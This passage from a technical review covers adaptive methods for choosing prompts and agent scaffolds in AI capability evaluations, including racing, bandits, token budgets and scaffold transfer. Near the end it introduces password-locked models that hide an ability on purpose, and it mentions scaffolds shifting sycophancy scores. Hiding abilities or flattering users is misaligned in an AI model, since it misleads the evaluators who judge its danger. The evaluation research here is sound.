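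Zhou and colleagues claim that their procedures need only 5% to 15% of the usual resources, but the results varied more than that. The share of the table needed for success in all 50 replays ranged from just under 5% on the full AlpacaEval table to more than 20% on the GSM8K prompts. The GSM8K prompts were the hardest case and also the most like an evaluator's problem, because they were all used with one model. A fifth of the GSM8K table is about 32,000 answers, or an average of 157 per prompt.

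These success rates count near-ties as correct. Under one measure, a choice is correct if it scores within 0.1 or 1 percentage point of the winner. Under another, it is correct if it does not differ significantly from the winner on McNemar's test, which uses only the items that exactly one of the two candidates passes. The second measure can be lenient, since two prompts that disagree on a fifth of the 784 questions can differ by four percentage points without the difference being significant at the 1% level.

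The theorem for UCB-E doesn't cover the hardest of these results. Zhou and colleagues set the constant a to 1 on every table, but on the GSM8K prompts the theorem holds for a value that large only if the budget is about 96% of the table. UCB-E still worked, which is further evidence that the bounds are loose.

### Predicting untested scores

The second version of UCB-E fills the empty cells of the table with predictions from a low-rank factorisation, which assumes that a few numbers per candidate and per question explain most of the scores. Zhou and colleagues got the best results with one number per candidate and one per question. The predicted score is then the product of the two, so a stronger candidate gets a higher prediction on every question, and every candidate gets a higher prediction on an easier question.

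Their procedure first tests a random 5% of the cells. It then fits 64 such models, each on a slightly different subset of the results, and uses the differences between their predictions as a measure of uncertainty. At each step it averages each prompt's observed and predicted scores, adds a bonus for uncertainty, and picks the prompt with the highest total. It tests that prompt on the questions where the models' predictions differ most.

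On easy tables, the predictions didn't help, and plain UCB-E needed 2 to 3 percentage points less of the table. On the two prompt tables, prediction reduced the share of the table needed by about 10 percentage points. Most of that benefit seems to come from how the questions are chosen. When Zhou and colleagues used the predictions only to estimate averages and left the rest of UCB-E unchanged, the procedure did much worse on the GSM8K prompts.

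Tolochinsky, Tenzer and Romano (2026), in *Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank Factorization*, explain the danger of relying on predicted scores. If the predictions are systematically too low for one candidate, more predictions won't correct the error, and the procedure may stop testing the best candidate. Their method, PULSE, corrects the predictions with each new result. Leaving out a weight that shrinks poor predictions, its estimate after drawing a random untested question is

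(1/n) · [observed passes + sum of predictions for untested questions + u · (s − ŝ)],

where n is the number of questions, u is the number not yet tested, and s and ŝ are the actual and predicted scores on the new question.

Suppose a prompt has passed 12 of its first 20 questions out of 100, and the predictions for the other 80 add up to 50. The next question has a predicted score of 0.6. If the prompt passes it, the estimate is (12 + 50 + 32)/100 = 94%. If it fails, the estimate is (12 + 50 − 48)/100 = 14%. Single estimates vary widely, but their expected value is exactly the prompt's true average over the 100 questions, however bad the predictions are. PULSE averages the estimates from all its draws. When predictions are good, the difference between actual and predicted scores, s − ŝ, is small and the estimates vary less. With the best weight, a correlation of 0.7 between predicted and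 actual scores roughly halves the variance.

Tolochinsky and colleagues tested PULSE on recorded answers from 2,200 language models to 12,000 questions from one benchmark and 9,500 from a mixture of five others. They also varied the difficulty by building pools of 1,000 models in which the top two were about 1, 2 or 3 points apart. Over 500 repetitions, PULSE needed up to 46% fewer calls than plain UCB-E to find the best model 95% of the time. A version that treated predictions as real scores did worst throughout, even worse than using no predictions.

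For PULSE, Tolochinsky and colleagues learned the features of the questions from the answers of 2,200 other, older models. An evaluator can do something similar if she has kept item-level results from earlier evaluations on the same tasks. But if she is comparing eight new scaffolds on a new benchmark, she has almost no data to predict from.

### Racing inside a prompt search

CAPO, the prompt optimiser by Zehle and colleagues, uses racing as one step in a longer search. It starts with a population of μ prompts, has a language model combine and reword some of them, and races the old and new prompts together to choose which μ to keep. It then repeats the cycle.

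CAPO divides the development questions into blocks of equal size, large enough for a t-test to be valid on a single block, which usually means at least 30 questions. It starts a race by running every prompt in it on the first block, and it stores the scores for later races. Then it compares the prompts in pairs with a paired t-test at a significance level of 0.2, without correcting for the number of tests. It drops a prompt only if more than μ others are significantly better. If more than μ prompts remain, it moves to the next block. The race ends when μ prompts are left. If it reaches a maximum number of blocks first, the μ prompts with the best average scores survive. The scores include a small penalty for long prompts.

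A significance level of 0.2 is permissive, but Zehle and colleagues argue that losing the best prompt is very unlikely because several tests would have to go wrong at once. The protection is weaker than this suggests, because all the tests use the same answers from the best prompt, so one unlucky block hurts it in every comparison. CAPO also needs several survivors to produce new prompts. An evaluator who wants a single winner has to keep eliminating prompts, and with a small μ she loses most of the protection.

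Elimination also depends on which candidates are compared. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (2026) describes a rule that compares the worst model only with the next-worst and drops the worst if the difference is significant. That suits a study of rankings, where the order at the bottom matters. In a search for the best candidate, however, two similarly weak candidates could both stay in the race long after falling far behind the leader, because neither is significantly worse than the other. CAPO avoids this by comparing candidates with the whole population.

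Zehle and colleagues tested CAPO with three models of 24 to 70 billion parameters on five datasets. Each search could use five million input tokens and 300 development questions, and they scored the final prompt on 500 held-out questions. CAPO had the best average in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset. Its largest lead, 21 points, was on GSM8K with Llama-3.3-70B. That lead came mostly from the worked examples that CAPO adds to its prompts, not from racing. Without the examples, the score fell from 73.7% to 59.2%.

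An experiment on two datasets compared the search with and without racing. Racing saved 44% of the evaluations on average and produced fairly good prompts much sooner. But with the same token budget, the search without racing ended slightly ahead, with 75.0% against 73.7% on GSM8K and 89.2% against 88.8% on AG News, a set of news articles to sort by topic. These differences are within one standard deviation, and with only three repetitions the difference on GSM8K has a standard error of about 2.8 points. The experiment can't rule out that racing helps or harms the final prompt by several points. It does show that saving 44% of the evaluations need not improve the final result, even when the search can use the saved evaluations on new prompts.

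The starting pool affected performance more than racing did. When CAPO began with generic instructions instead of ones written for mathematics problems, its GSM8K score rose by nine points to 82.9%. Zehle and colleagues suggest that the generic prompts let the search explore more freely. The gain illustrates that even perfect selection leaves the shortfall M − μ₁ unchanged.

*MO-CAPO* (Büssing, Schlager and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to searches with two goals, accuracy and the cost of using the prompt. Usually no single prompt is best on both, so the search looks for the Pareto front, the set of prompts for which no other prompt is better on one goal and at least as good on the other. MO-CAPO replaces the race with a form of intensification, in which a new prompt gets more evaluations only while it remains competitive with the current front. The idea comes from an algorithm-tuning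 method that stops testing a new candidate once an existing one is better on both goals.

Across four tasks and three models, MO-CAPO beat a standard evolutionary method in 8 of 12 cases, and it often reached competitive results with a considerably smaller budget. The experiment compared whole search methods, so the result can't be credited to early stopping alone. The measure was realistic, though, because the prompt for a given trade-off was chosen by its development scores and then judged on test questions, as a user would do. An evaluator who wants an upper bound would normally care only about accuracy, but the Pareto front is useful if she has to report what attackers with different budgets could achieve.

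### Paired rejection and a price on every run

*Cutting LLM Evaluation Costs with SySRs* tested its paired version of successive rejects on 15 standard benchmarks. The method had a lower average error rate than every baseline and needed the smallest worst-case budget for finding the best model reliably. The reported cost reduction is up to a factor of three, which is smaller than BanditEval's headline figure. But SySRs has no parameter to tune, so its results are less likely to depend on settings that an evaluator could not have known beforehand.

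Xie and colleagues' method, GittinsEval, assigns a cost to each run. It starts with a prior for each configuration's success rate, with a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and updates it after each batch of questions. With batches of eight, the first batch's result gets a weight of 56% in the updated estimate. The estimate rises from 50% to 64% if a configuration passes six of its first eight questions, and falls to 22% if it fails all eight.

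The evaluator then calculates each configuration's Gittins index, which is the smallest guaranteed score she would accept instead of continuing to test it. The index is high if the configuration has done well, if it has few results so far and might still turn out to be excellent, or if its runs are cheap. She always tests the configuration with the highest index, and stops when that configuration has already answered every question. If she has to stop sooner, she chooses the configuration with the highest estimate minus one standard deviation, which guards against picking one that just had a lucky first batch.

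When all runs cost the same, Xie and colleagues treat 100 answers as equal to one percentage point of benchmark score. At that rate, an evaluator would use at most 500 runs to raise a measured success rate from zero to 5%. If the 5% determines whether a model counts as dangerous, she should give each run far less weight relative to score and accept a longer search.

The experiments compared GittinsEval with seven other methods, including SySRs and UCB-E with and without prediction. They used three of the BanditEval tables and all 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice test, with 1,500 configurations per subject. GittinsEval's average simple regret was often close to zero after 1% to 2% of the cost of exhaustive testing. Its stopping rule usually took effect at 1% to 10% of that cost, after the regret had levelled off.

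Its lead over UCB-E and SySRs was clearest on MMLU at low budgets. The size of the pool probably explains part of this. UCB-E tests every configuration once before it starts to choose. On a subject with 150 questions, testing each of 1,500 configurations on a first batch of two questions uses more than 1% of the table. A method with a prior can concentrate on good configurations before it has tried them all. This helps when many configurations are nearly as good as the best, but is risky when only one works.

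A form of Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible success rate for each candidate and tests the one with the highest draw, did about as well as GittinsEval on GSM8K and PIQA when all runs cost the same. Two Bayesian optimisation methods, which use a statistical model of how settings affect scores, sometimes had lower regret than GittinsEval on MMLU subjects with few questions. Of the 57 MMLU subjects, these are the closest in size to agent benchmarks.

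The strongest results also use information that an evaluator would not have. Xie and colleagues tested one version with the general prior and another with a prior based on the average scores in the tables themselves. The second version usually had lower regret, most clearly on hard subjects. In a real evaluation, that information would have to come from related tasks or a separate sample. The general prior fits a pool poorly when its best scaffold succeeds 5% of the time.

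GittinsEval is designed to maximise a single score. Xie and colleagues mention concurrent work by Xue and colleagues that instead treats cost-aware evaluation as a multi-objective bandit problem, in which each run returns several measurements. The aim is to find the best trade-offs between them, as in MO-CAPO, but the candidates come from a fixed pool.

### From models to prompts

An evaluator usually has one model and wants the best prompt or scaffold for it, but most of the largest savings come from choosing among models.

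| Method | Candidates in the experiments | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| TRIPLE | Prompts for one model | 12% to 16% higher accuracy than equal allocation with 150 runs |
| UCB-E, with or without prediction | Prompts in two tables, models in four | Under 5% to over 20% of the table |
| CAPO | Prompts for one model | 44% fewer evaluations |
| SySRs | Models | Cost lower by up to a factor of three |
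| PULSE | Models | Up to 46% fewer calls than UCB-E |
| GittinsEval | Models with different settings or prompt templates | Often 1% to 2% of the exhaustive cost |

Results for prompts may differ from those for models. Prompts for one model tend to have similar scores, which Zhou and colleagues suggest is why their two prompt tables were the hardest. But prompts for one model probably also succeed and fail on the same questions more often than different models do, which favours paired methods. SySRs may therefore work well for prompts too, but its 15 benchmarks compare models, so they don't show whether it does.

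GittinsEval's figure of 1% to 2% is harder to transfer. Xie and colleagues used the GSM8K and PIQA tables that compare models, not the two that compare prompts, which Zhou and colleagues had found hardest. The 1,500 MMLU configurations combine 15 models with 100 prompt templates, so a method can remove most of the regret by finding a strong model and any reasonable template. An evaluator whose model is fixed has to separate the templates, and these averages are least informative about that task.

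The gaps between prompts also vary greatly by task. In Zehle and colleagues' experiments with Llama-3.3-70B, the initial prompts averaged 97.7% on a test of cause and effect, and CAPO's best prompts reached 98.3%. When the task was to classify sentences as subjective or objective, the initial prompts averaged 62% and CAPO's best reached 91.6%. Racing could save nearly all the selection runs on the first task at almost no risk, since any prompt would do. On the second task, a poor choice could lower the score by about 30 points.

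Most of the models in the prompt experiments are small or old, including GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Mistral-7B. Zehle and colleagues acknowledge that their study covers only smaller models and that its datasets are all older than the models, so the test questions may have been in the training data. Newer models might perform equally well with any clear wording, which would shrink the gaps between prompts. The gaps between scaffolds might remain, as the difference between two harnesses on ARC-AGI-3 shows.

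### Percentages on a small benchmark

The percentage of runs saved by early elimination, compared with testing every candidate on every question, depends heavily on the number of questions. The number of runs needed to tell two candidates apart depends mostly on the gap between their scores and on how their results correlate. Adding questions to the benchmark hardly changes that number, but exhaustive testing then takes more runs, so the percentage saved is larger.

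On the GSM8K table, which has 1,000 questions, 2% of the work is an average of 20 answers per configuration. An evaluator who gave eight scaffolds the same average of 20 tasks each on a 100-task benchmark would use 160 of the 800 runs, so she would save 80% of the work rather than 98%. On AlpacaEval, where the winner was obvious, 5% of the table was still 40 answers per model, which would be 40% of a 100-task benchmark.

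Question-and-answer benchmarks also suit adaptive procedures because each answer is quick and cheap. A full test of 205 prompts on 784 GSM8K questions took Zhou and colleagues 78 hours on one graphics processor, or about 1.7 seconds per answer. When each run takes hours, evaluators want to start many at once. A procedure that waits for one batch before choosing the next may save money but take longer than running everything at once. Larger batches reduce the waiting but make the choices worse. In Zhou and colleagues' tests of prediction with UCB-E, batches of 128 did much worse than batches of 32, especially on hard tables.

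Tables of agent results are rare because every cell costs money to fill. Tolochinsky and colleagues cite a cost of up to $2,829 for a single evaluation on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, and roughly $40,000 for a comparison of nine models on nine agent benchmarks. Both figures are for one run per task. An agent that sometimes fails a task it can solve needs several runs per task, and a table with one result per cell can't show how much that randomness would affect which configurations are eliminated early.

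### Averages and rare large losses

Average regret doesn't show how often a procedure fails badly, and those failures matter most to a capability evaluation. A procedure with an average regret of half a point may lose half a point in every search, or ten points in one search out of twenty. Either is acceptable to someone who uses prompts in a product, but an evaluator who runs one search and compares the result with a safety threshold may be badly misled by a ten-point loss.

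The main comparisons plot averages. Xie and colleagues average the regret over 20 runs for each MMLU subject and then over subjects, and their error bars show the uncertainty of the mean. Zhou and colleagues count successes, which is more informative about rare failures. However, 50 successes in 50 replays are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 6% at the 95% confidence level. The 500 repetitions used by Tolochinsky and colleagues could reveal much rarer failures, but a success count doesn't measure how much the evaluator loses when the procedure picks the wrong candidate.

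In TRIPLE's second pipeline, the prompts chosen by continuous rejects scored an average of 74% on an adjective-ordering task, with a standard deviation of 21 points. Some searches must therefore have ended with prompts far below the average. Poor selection may be the cause, but each search also generated its own prompts, and some pools may have contained nothing better. Separating these two causes would require testing the dropped prompts in full.

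The length of a selection run can have bad outliers too. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) simulated best-arm identification using the accuracies of 34 image classifiers and of 11 language models. In one set of simulations, the longest run lasted up to 7 times the average with one stopping threshold and up to 15 times with another. An evaluator who uses a fixed-confidence procedure and budgets for its average length may therefore have to stop without a decision.

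A replay could measure these risks directly without extra model calls. Besides the average regret, researchers could report how often regret exceeds five or ten points, and how large it is in the worst 5% of replays. They could also report how often the procedure drops the table's winner at its first cut. For an evaluator who can run only one search, those figures would be more useful than the percentage of runs saved.

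## Measurements of agents whose ranking changes with longer runs

The experiments on prompts used short runs, usually one question and one answer. An agent may work on a task for hours, and its chance of success depends on how long it can continue. Agent benchmarks also tend to be small. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) analyses results from the UK's AI Security Institute on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden string. With five runs per task and up to 50 million tokens per run, testing one model with one scaffold could take 17.75 billion tokens. The paper also covers The Last Ones, a benchmark consisting of a single simulated network attack with 32 steps.

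An evaluator can save compute on such runs by using a smaller random sample of tasks, which only adds noise, or by shortening each run, which changes the success rate she is measuring.

### Two success curves that cross

Suppose an evaluator compares a quick scaffold, which starts acting immediately, with a planning scaffold, which spends its first ten steps on a plan and later retries whatever failed. Their success rates after t steps are

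quick: 0.40 · (1 − e^(−t/20))

planning: 0.60 · (1 − e^(−(t−10)/60)), and zero for the first ten steps.

| Run length | Quick scaffold | Planning scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| 20 steps | 25% | 9% |
| 40 steps | 35% | 24% |
| 80 steps | 39% | 41% |
| 160 steps | 40% | 55% |

The curves cross at about 73 steps. If the evaluator wants to know what the model can do in 160 steps but eliminates a scaffold based on 20-step runs, she will probably drop the better one. If results are independent, the chance of this is about 83% after ten tasks, 97% after 40 and 99.9% after 100. Running more tasks therefore makes false elimination more likely here, whereas it made it less likely in the earlier examples.

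She would do better to keep the runs long and use fewer tasks. Eighty tasks of 20 steps and ten tasks of 160 steps both take 1,600 steps if every run uses its full limit. She would choose the quick scaffold 99.7% of the time with the short runs, but the planning scaffold about 75% of the time with the long runs, even though the long runs are noisy.

If the evaluator drops the planning scaffold and reports the quick one's 20-step score, she reports 25% when the model can reach 55% in 160 steps. This 30-point gap combines two errors. The quick scaffold itself improves from 25% to 40% with longer runs, so she can correct 15 points by running it for longer. The other 15 points are simple regret, which she can recover only by bringing back the planning scaffold.

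A general rise in scores with longer runs makes any short-run score too low, but it doesn't change which scaffold is best. Given enough tasks, early elimination goes wrong only if the scaffolds' score curves cross. With few tasks, it can also go wrong when the curves don't cross, because success rates in short runs may be so close to zero that the first cut is mostly luck.

### Successive halving for scores that settle

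Jamieson and Talwalkar (2015), in *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization*, studied a similar problem in training machine-learning models. Their candidates are training settings, each scored by a partly trained model's error, which settles at a final value as training continues. They use sequential halving, which they call successive halving, but the survivors of each cut train for longer instead of being tested on more questions. They call the problem non-stochastic because they treat each candidate's scores as a sequence fixed in advance, with no random sampling.

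For scaffolds, let νₖ be the success rate at which candidate k eventually settles, and let Δₖ now be the gap between the best candidate's final rate and candidate k's. Let T(x) be the run length from which every candidate stays within x of its final rate. Once each of two candidates is less than half their gap away from its final rate, the one with the higher final rate must be ahead. The comparison with candidate i is therefore reliable beyond a run length of T(Δᵢ/2). Jamieson and Talwalkar prove that halving finds the best of K candidates if its budget, in units of run length, exceeds

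2 · ⌈log₂K⌉ · the largest value of i · (1 + T(Δᵢ/2)), over i = 2, …, K,

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. This resembles the hardness H₂ from the fixed-budget theory, with the time a curve takes to settle in place of the 1/Δᵢ² tasks needed to average out noise. In the example, the final rates are 40% and 60%, so both curves have to be within 10 points of them. The quick scaffold gets there after 28 steps and the planning scaffold after 118.

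The evaluator can't calculate T, because she doesn't know how fast the curves settle. Hoeffding's inequality describes how quickly an average of noisy pass-or-fail scores approaches the true rate, whatever that rate is, but no such law applies to run length. A scaffold that has solved nothing after 200 steps could in principle solve everything after 2,000. Jamieson and Talwalkar conclude that, without further assumptions, nobody can ever rule out a candidate with certainty, or verify that a candidate is the best or even close to it. Halving can be run without knowing T, and it still works well if the curves settle early.

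The savings also depend on the number of candidates, K. Jamieson and Talwalkar compare a budget that is sufficient for halving with one that equal allocation needs in the worst case, assuming that final scores are evenly spaced between 0 and 1 and that errors shrink roughly as 1/t. The ratio of the first budget to the second is about 4K·log₂K to K². With 100 candidates, this is about 2,700 to 10,000, but with eight it is 96 to 64, so the guarantee for halving requires a larger budget than equal allocation does.

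The same thing happens if the evaluator has one planning scaffold and seven quick ones. Ignoring noise, she can pick the planning scaffold once every run has lasted 73 steps, which takes 584 steps per task. Halving also has to run all eight scaffolds for 73 steps before its first cut, and it uses another 584 steps in each of its two later rounds, for a total of 1,752.

The pools in Jamieson and Talwalkar's experiments were mostly larger. With 100 settings for one type of classifier, halving reached the same low error as equal allocation more than ten times faster. Training is also easy to pause and resume. But to continue an agent's run, the evaluator has to save the agent's history and the state of the agent's computer, or rerun the early steps. And if the scaffold gives the model its step limit, a 20-step run may be quite different from the first 20 steps of a 160-step run.

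### How Hyperband hedges

An evaluator with a fixed budget can start many candidates on short runs or a few on long ones. The right choice depends on how quickly the candidates' score curves settle, which she doesn't know. *Hyperband* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2016) deals with this by running several halving schedules with different starting lengths. The evaluator sets the maximum run length R and the factor η by which each cut shrinks the pool, and the paper recommends an η of 3 or 4. The most aggressive schedule starts with many candidates on very short runs. Each later schedule starts with fewer candidates on longer runs, and the last one gives every candidate the full length with no early cuts. Hyperband returns the candidate with the best score from any schedule.

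With an η of 2, a shortest run of 20 steps and a maximum of 160, their formula gives four schedules. The table shows how many scaffolds run at each length.

| Starting length | 20 steps | 40 steps | 80 steps | 160 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 steps | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 40 steps | – | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| 80 steps | – | – | 4 | 2 |
| 160 steps | – | – | – | 4 |

Suppose again that one of eight scaffolds is the planning one and the other seven are quick. Ignoring noise, the schedules that start at 20 and 40 steps always drop the planning scaffold. The other two each draw four scaffolds at random and find the planning scaffold if it is among them, which happens half the time. Hyperband therefore has a 75% chance of finding it, while the most aggressive schedule alone has none.

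This hedge takes too many steps when the pool is small. Each of the four schedules takes 640 steps per task, for a total of 2,560, while running all eight scaffolds for the full 160 steps takes only 1,280. The evaluator could reuse runs between schedules, but she would still have little reason to prefer Hyperband to testing every scaffold at full length. Hyperband is designed for a practically unlimited supply of candidates, such as random combinations of training settings or machine-written scaffolds.

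Li and colleagues tested Hyperband on image classifiers. On a small network for recognising handwritten digits, a schedule of intermediate aggressiveness worked best, and Hyperband nearly matched it. In a larger experiment, the most aggressive schedule, used alone, clearly beat every other method on two of three datasets, so early results there must have been a good guide to final ones. Agents may be different, because a classifier improves gradually during training, while an agent can spend most of a run on preparation and then solve the task in one step.

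### Scores that rise with the token budget

McFadyen and colleagues made the widest measurement of run length, testing up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. For the five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, they used a single scaffold, ReAct, in which the model takes an action, sees the result and repeats. They replaced old history with summaries when it grew too long and let the model submit new answers after a wrong one. They ran these tests both with and without telling the model whether each answer was correct. The cybersecurity results came from earlier tests with a similar procedure.

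They computed a success curve from the finished runs. A run that first produced a correct answer after κ tokens counts as a failure at token limits below κ and as a success at limits of κ or more. Averaging over runs gives the success rate at every limit shorter than the one used in the runs, without extra runs.

On the capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models were still improving at the 50-million-token limit, by at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. On The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at 100 million. On FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, scores rose by an average of 11.7 points when the limit increased from the usual one million tokens to ten million, although McFadyen and colleagues used only 12 of the problems. The gain was similar on Humanity's Last Exam, which contains expert questions from many fields. On SWE-Bench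 Pro, a software-engineering benchmark, nearly doubling the usual limit of 16 million tokens added only 0.3 points.

These curves show that short runs can understate a model's ability by a lot or by almost nothing, depending on the benchmark. Each benchmark has results for only one scaffold, so the curves can't show whether the ranking of scaffolds changes. The curves also can never fall, because a run keeps its credit once any of its answers is correct. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer in the condition without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks. On the medical benchmark HealthBench, models often reached a correct answer and then replaced it with a worse one. A scaffold that has to decide for itself when to stop might therefore do worse with longer runs.

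A higher limit also has no effect if the model starts repeating itself before reaching it. McFadyen and colleagues ended a run when the model gave essentially the same answer three times in a row. Without feedback, this ended 92% of runs on SWE-Bench Pro and 94% on FrontierMath, and the other runs ran out of tokens. Two scaffolds with the same limit may therefore use very different amounts of it. A scaffold that makes the model try a new approach after each failure could keep improving long after the other has started repeating answers.

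An agent that runs out of tokens may not do better with more. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that one model hit its limit on about 81% of the tasks it failed on Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag tasks, yet improved only negligibly with a much larger budget. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that success on Cybench rose with spending, though unevenly. It also found that Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest on BOTS v1, a defensive security benchmark, and cost less than some of its competitors. These results compare models rather than scaffolds, so they don't show whether a short race would drop the wrong scaffold.

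### One long run or ten short ones

McFadyen and colleagues found crossing curves when they compared two ways of spending the same number of tokens on a task. The model gets either one long run or ten independent runs with a tenth of the tokens each, and the ten runs count as a success if any one of them succeeds. The single long run does better at small budgets, because a tenth of the budget is too little to make progress, but the ten short runs overtake it at larger budgets.

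| Benchmark | Total tokens at which ten runs overtake one | One run at the highest budget | Ten runs at the highest budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | About 23,000 | 50.1% | 78.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | About 219,000 | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| TerminalBench | 5 to 10 million | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| FrontierMath | 9 to 10 million | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 23 to 30 million | 67.3% | 70.1% |

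On TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, an evaluator who compared the two methods at one million tokens per task would drop the ten short runs, even though they score six points higher at ten million tokens. On HealthBench, the better method already leads at 23,000 tokens, so dropping the other one early would be safe at almost any realistic budget.

Like joint coverage, the figures for ten runs are realistic only for someone who can recognise a success. A patient, for example, can't easily tell which of ten medical answers is best. The three-point difference on FrontierMath is based on 12 problems, too few to establish which method is better there.

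This comparison is the clearest evidence of crossing among these experiments, but both methods use the same ReAct scaffold. To find out whether a planning scaffold overtakes a plain one, researchers would have to vary both the scaffold and the run length. This needn't take many extra runs. *Beyond Success Rate* recommends imposing lower limits on finished runs, so that every comparison between budgets uses the same model on the same run. An evaluator could run every scaffold at full length on a few tasks, compute the scores at each shorter limit, and find the length after which the ranking stops changing. She could then use that length for the remaining tasks. With only ten tasks, the ranking at each limit would be noisy, and the method assumes that the scaffolds don't adapt their plans to the limit.

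### Comparisons of scaffolds at a single run length

*Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, compares the coding scaffolds that Anthropic and OpenAI build for their own models with METR's two general default scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. Triframe consults an advisor before every action. METR measured the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. It found no sign that Claude Code or Codex gave a longer time horizon than the default scaffolds for Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, so an evaluator who dropped the specialised scaffolds early would probably have lost little. But a time horizon is a single number for each model and scaffold, and two scaffolds with equal horizons could still have success curves that cross.

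Larger differences appear on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested five models with three scaffolds on 53 easier questions (Level 1) and 86 harder ones (Level 2), with three attempts at each. The scaffolds were ReAct; planner-actor-rater, in which the model alternates between planning, acting and reviewing its progress; and planner-then-executor, in which it writes a complete plan and then carries it out with a fresh prompt.

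The table gives success rates at Level 2. It excludes runs that ended because of a software fault in handling responses from Anthropic's service. The fault mainly affected the two planning scaffolds.

| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-then-executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 84% | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 74% | 71% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 51% | 24% |
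| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69% | 75% | 86% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 78% | 82% |

Planner-actor-rater outperformed ReAct with all three Claude models, and the 95% confidence intervals for its advantage were entirely above zero. The advantage was 6 points with Gemini and 2 points with GPT-5.5, and both intervals included zero. Counting the faulty runs as failures reduces the advantage from 28 points to 14 for Opus (95% interval 6 to 22) and from 19 points to 11 for Haiku (95% interval 2 to 20).

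Unlike the others, ReAct also had a web browser instead of a search tool, and it had no text editor. These differences may partly explain its lower scores. The two planning scaffolds had the same tools, so comparing them is cleaner.

Starace didn't vary the run length, so the experiment can't show whether the scaffolds' ranking changes with longer runs. It does show that it's hard to guess which scaffold a short limit would hurt. Planning needed longer runs in the worked example, but on the harder GAIA questions ReAct averaged 22 tool calls per attempt, compared with about 9 for planner-actor-rater and 6 for planner-then-executor. A limit of ten tool calls would probably have hurt ReAct most. For most of the models, ReAct was already behind, so the limit would have widened the gap without changing the ranking. But Haiku did better with ReAct than with planner-then-executor, and a tight limit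 might have reversed that order.

The ranking can also change with the difficulty of the tasks. With faulty runs counted as failures, ReAct was the best scaffold for Opus on the easier questions (83%, against 76% and 70% for the other two) and the worst on the harder ones. Without the faulty runs, the three scaffolds were within three points of one another on the easier questions. An evaluator who used the easier questions as a first round would have learned almost nothing about a 28-point difference on the harder ones.

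### Reusing a winner on another model

New models arrive every few months, and an evaluator could save the whole selection budget by reusing the scaffold that won on the previous model. This works only if scaffolds rank similarly on both models.

Starace used logistic regression to test whether a scaffold's effect depends on the model. One version of the regression gives each scaffold a single effect on the log-odds of success across all models. The other lets the effect vary by model, which adds eight parameters. If the effects did not vary, the test statistic would average about 8. It was 83 with the faulty runs counted as failures and 122 with them excluded, so the effects clearly differ by model.

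This test doesn't show that the best scaffold differs between models, because one scaffold could help every model by a different amount and still be best for all of them. The evidence for a reversal comes from the two planning scaffolds at Level 2, where Haiku did 26 points better with planner-actor-rater and Gemini did 11 points better with planner-then-executor. Counting each question once and ignoring the pairing, these differences are about 3.7 and 1.8 standard errors. The advantage of planner-actor-rater for Haiku is clear, and that of planner-then-executor for Gemini is likely but less certain.

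The number of points lost by reusing a winner on other models depends on which model it was chosen on. An evaluator who chose planner-actor-rater on Opus and reused it would lose 11 points on Gemini and 4 on GPT-5.5. If she chose planner-then-executor on Gemini, she would lose only 1 point on Opus and 3 on Sonnet, but 26 on Haiku. These losses are differences between measured scores, so some are partly due to luck.

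In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) found an even sharper reversal on safety benchmarks. One scaffold, map-reduce, splits a question into parts, sends them to separate copies of the model and combines the answers. On the same test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, this scaffold lowered the safety score of Opus 4.6 by 16.8 points and raised that of Llama 4 by 18.8 points, with the same questions for both models. Scaffolds may affect capability scores differently. But an average over models would have hidden both effects, and an evaluator who chooses a scaffold by its average performance on earlier models could miss similar effects.

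The choice between one long run and ten short ones doesn't always transfer from older models to newer ones. McFadyen and colleagues compared the two on five benchmarks, and on all five, newer models tended to gain less from splitting the budget. Even at the highest budget, GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs than with one long run, as did Opus 4.6 on TerminalBench. An evaluator who chose ten short runs based on an older model would have understated the newer models' performance. But each trend is based on only six models.

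METR's result is more encouraging for reuse, because its general scaffolds did about as well on two companies' models as the scaffolds those companies had built themselves. A reasonable compromise is to carry over several finalists and compare them again on the new model. In Starace's Level 2 results, the two best scaffolds for Opus include the best one for each of the other four models. Choosing finalists from Haiku's results would have worked less well, because its two best scaffolds leave out the one that is best for Gemini and GPT-5.5. Keeping two of the three scaffolds saves only a third of the runs, but the saving would be larger with a pool of twenty.

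The evaluator should also recheck the run length when a new model replaces an older one. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models that McFadyen and colleagues tested stopped improving fairly early, while the later ones mostly kept improving at larger budgets. A limit long enough to rank the scaffolds on an older model may be too short for its successor.

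## Experiments on models with a known hidden ability

In an ordinary evaluation, nobody knows the highest success rate the model could reach, so the evaluator can't tell how far her best scaffold falls short of it. Researchers get around this by hiding an ability in a model on purpose. They train the model to do well only when the prompt contains a password, then try to bring out the ability without the password. The share of the ability that a method recovers is

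(score with the method − locked score) / (password score − locked score).

If a locked model scores 20% without the password and 60% with it, a method that raises the score to 50% recovers 75% of the gap.

These studies compare elicitation methods. None of them tests a racing or elimination rule, so their lessons for selection are inferences.

### Password-locked models

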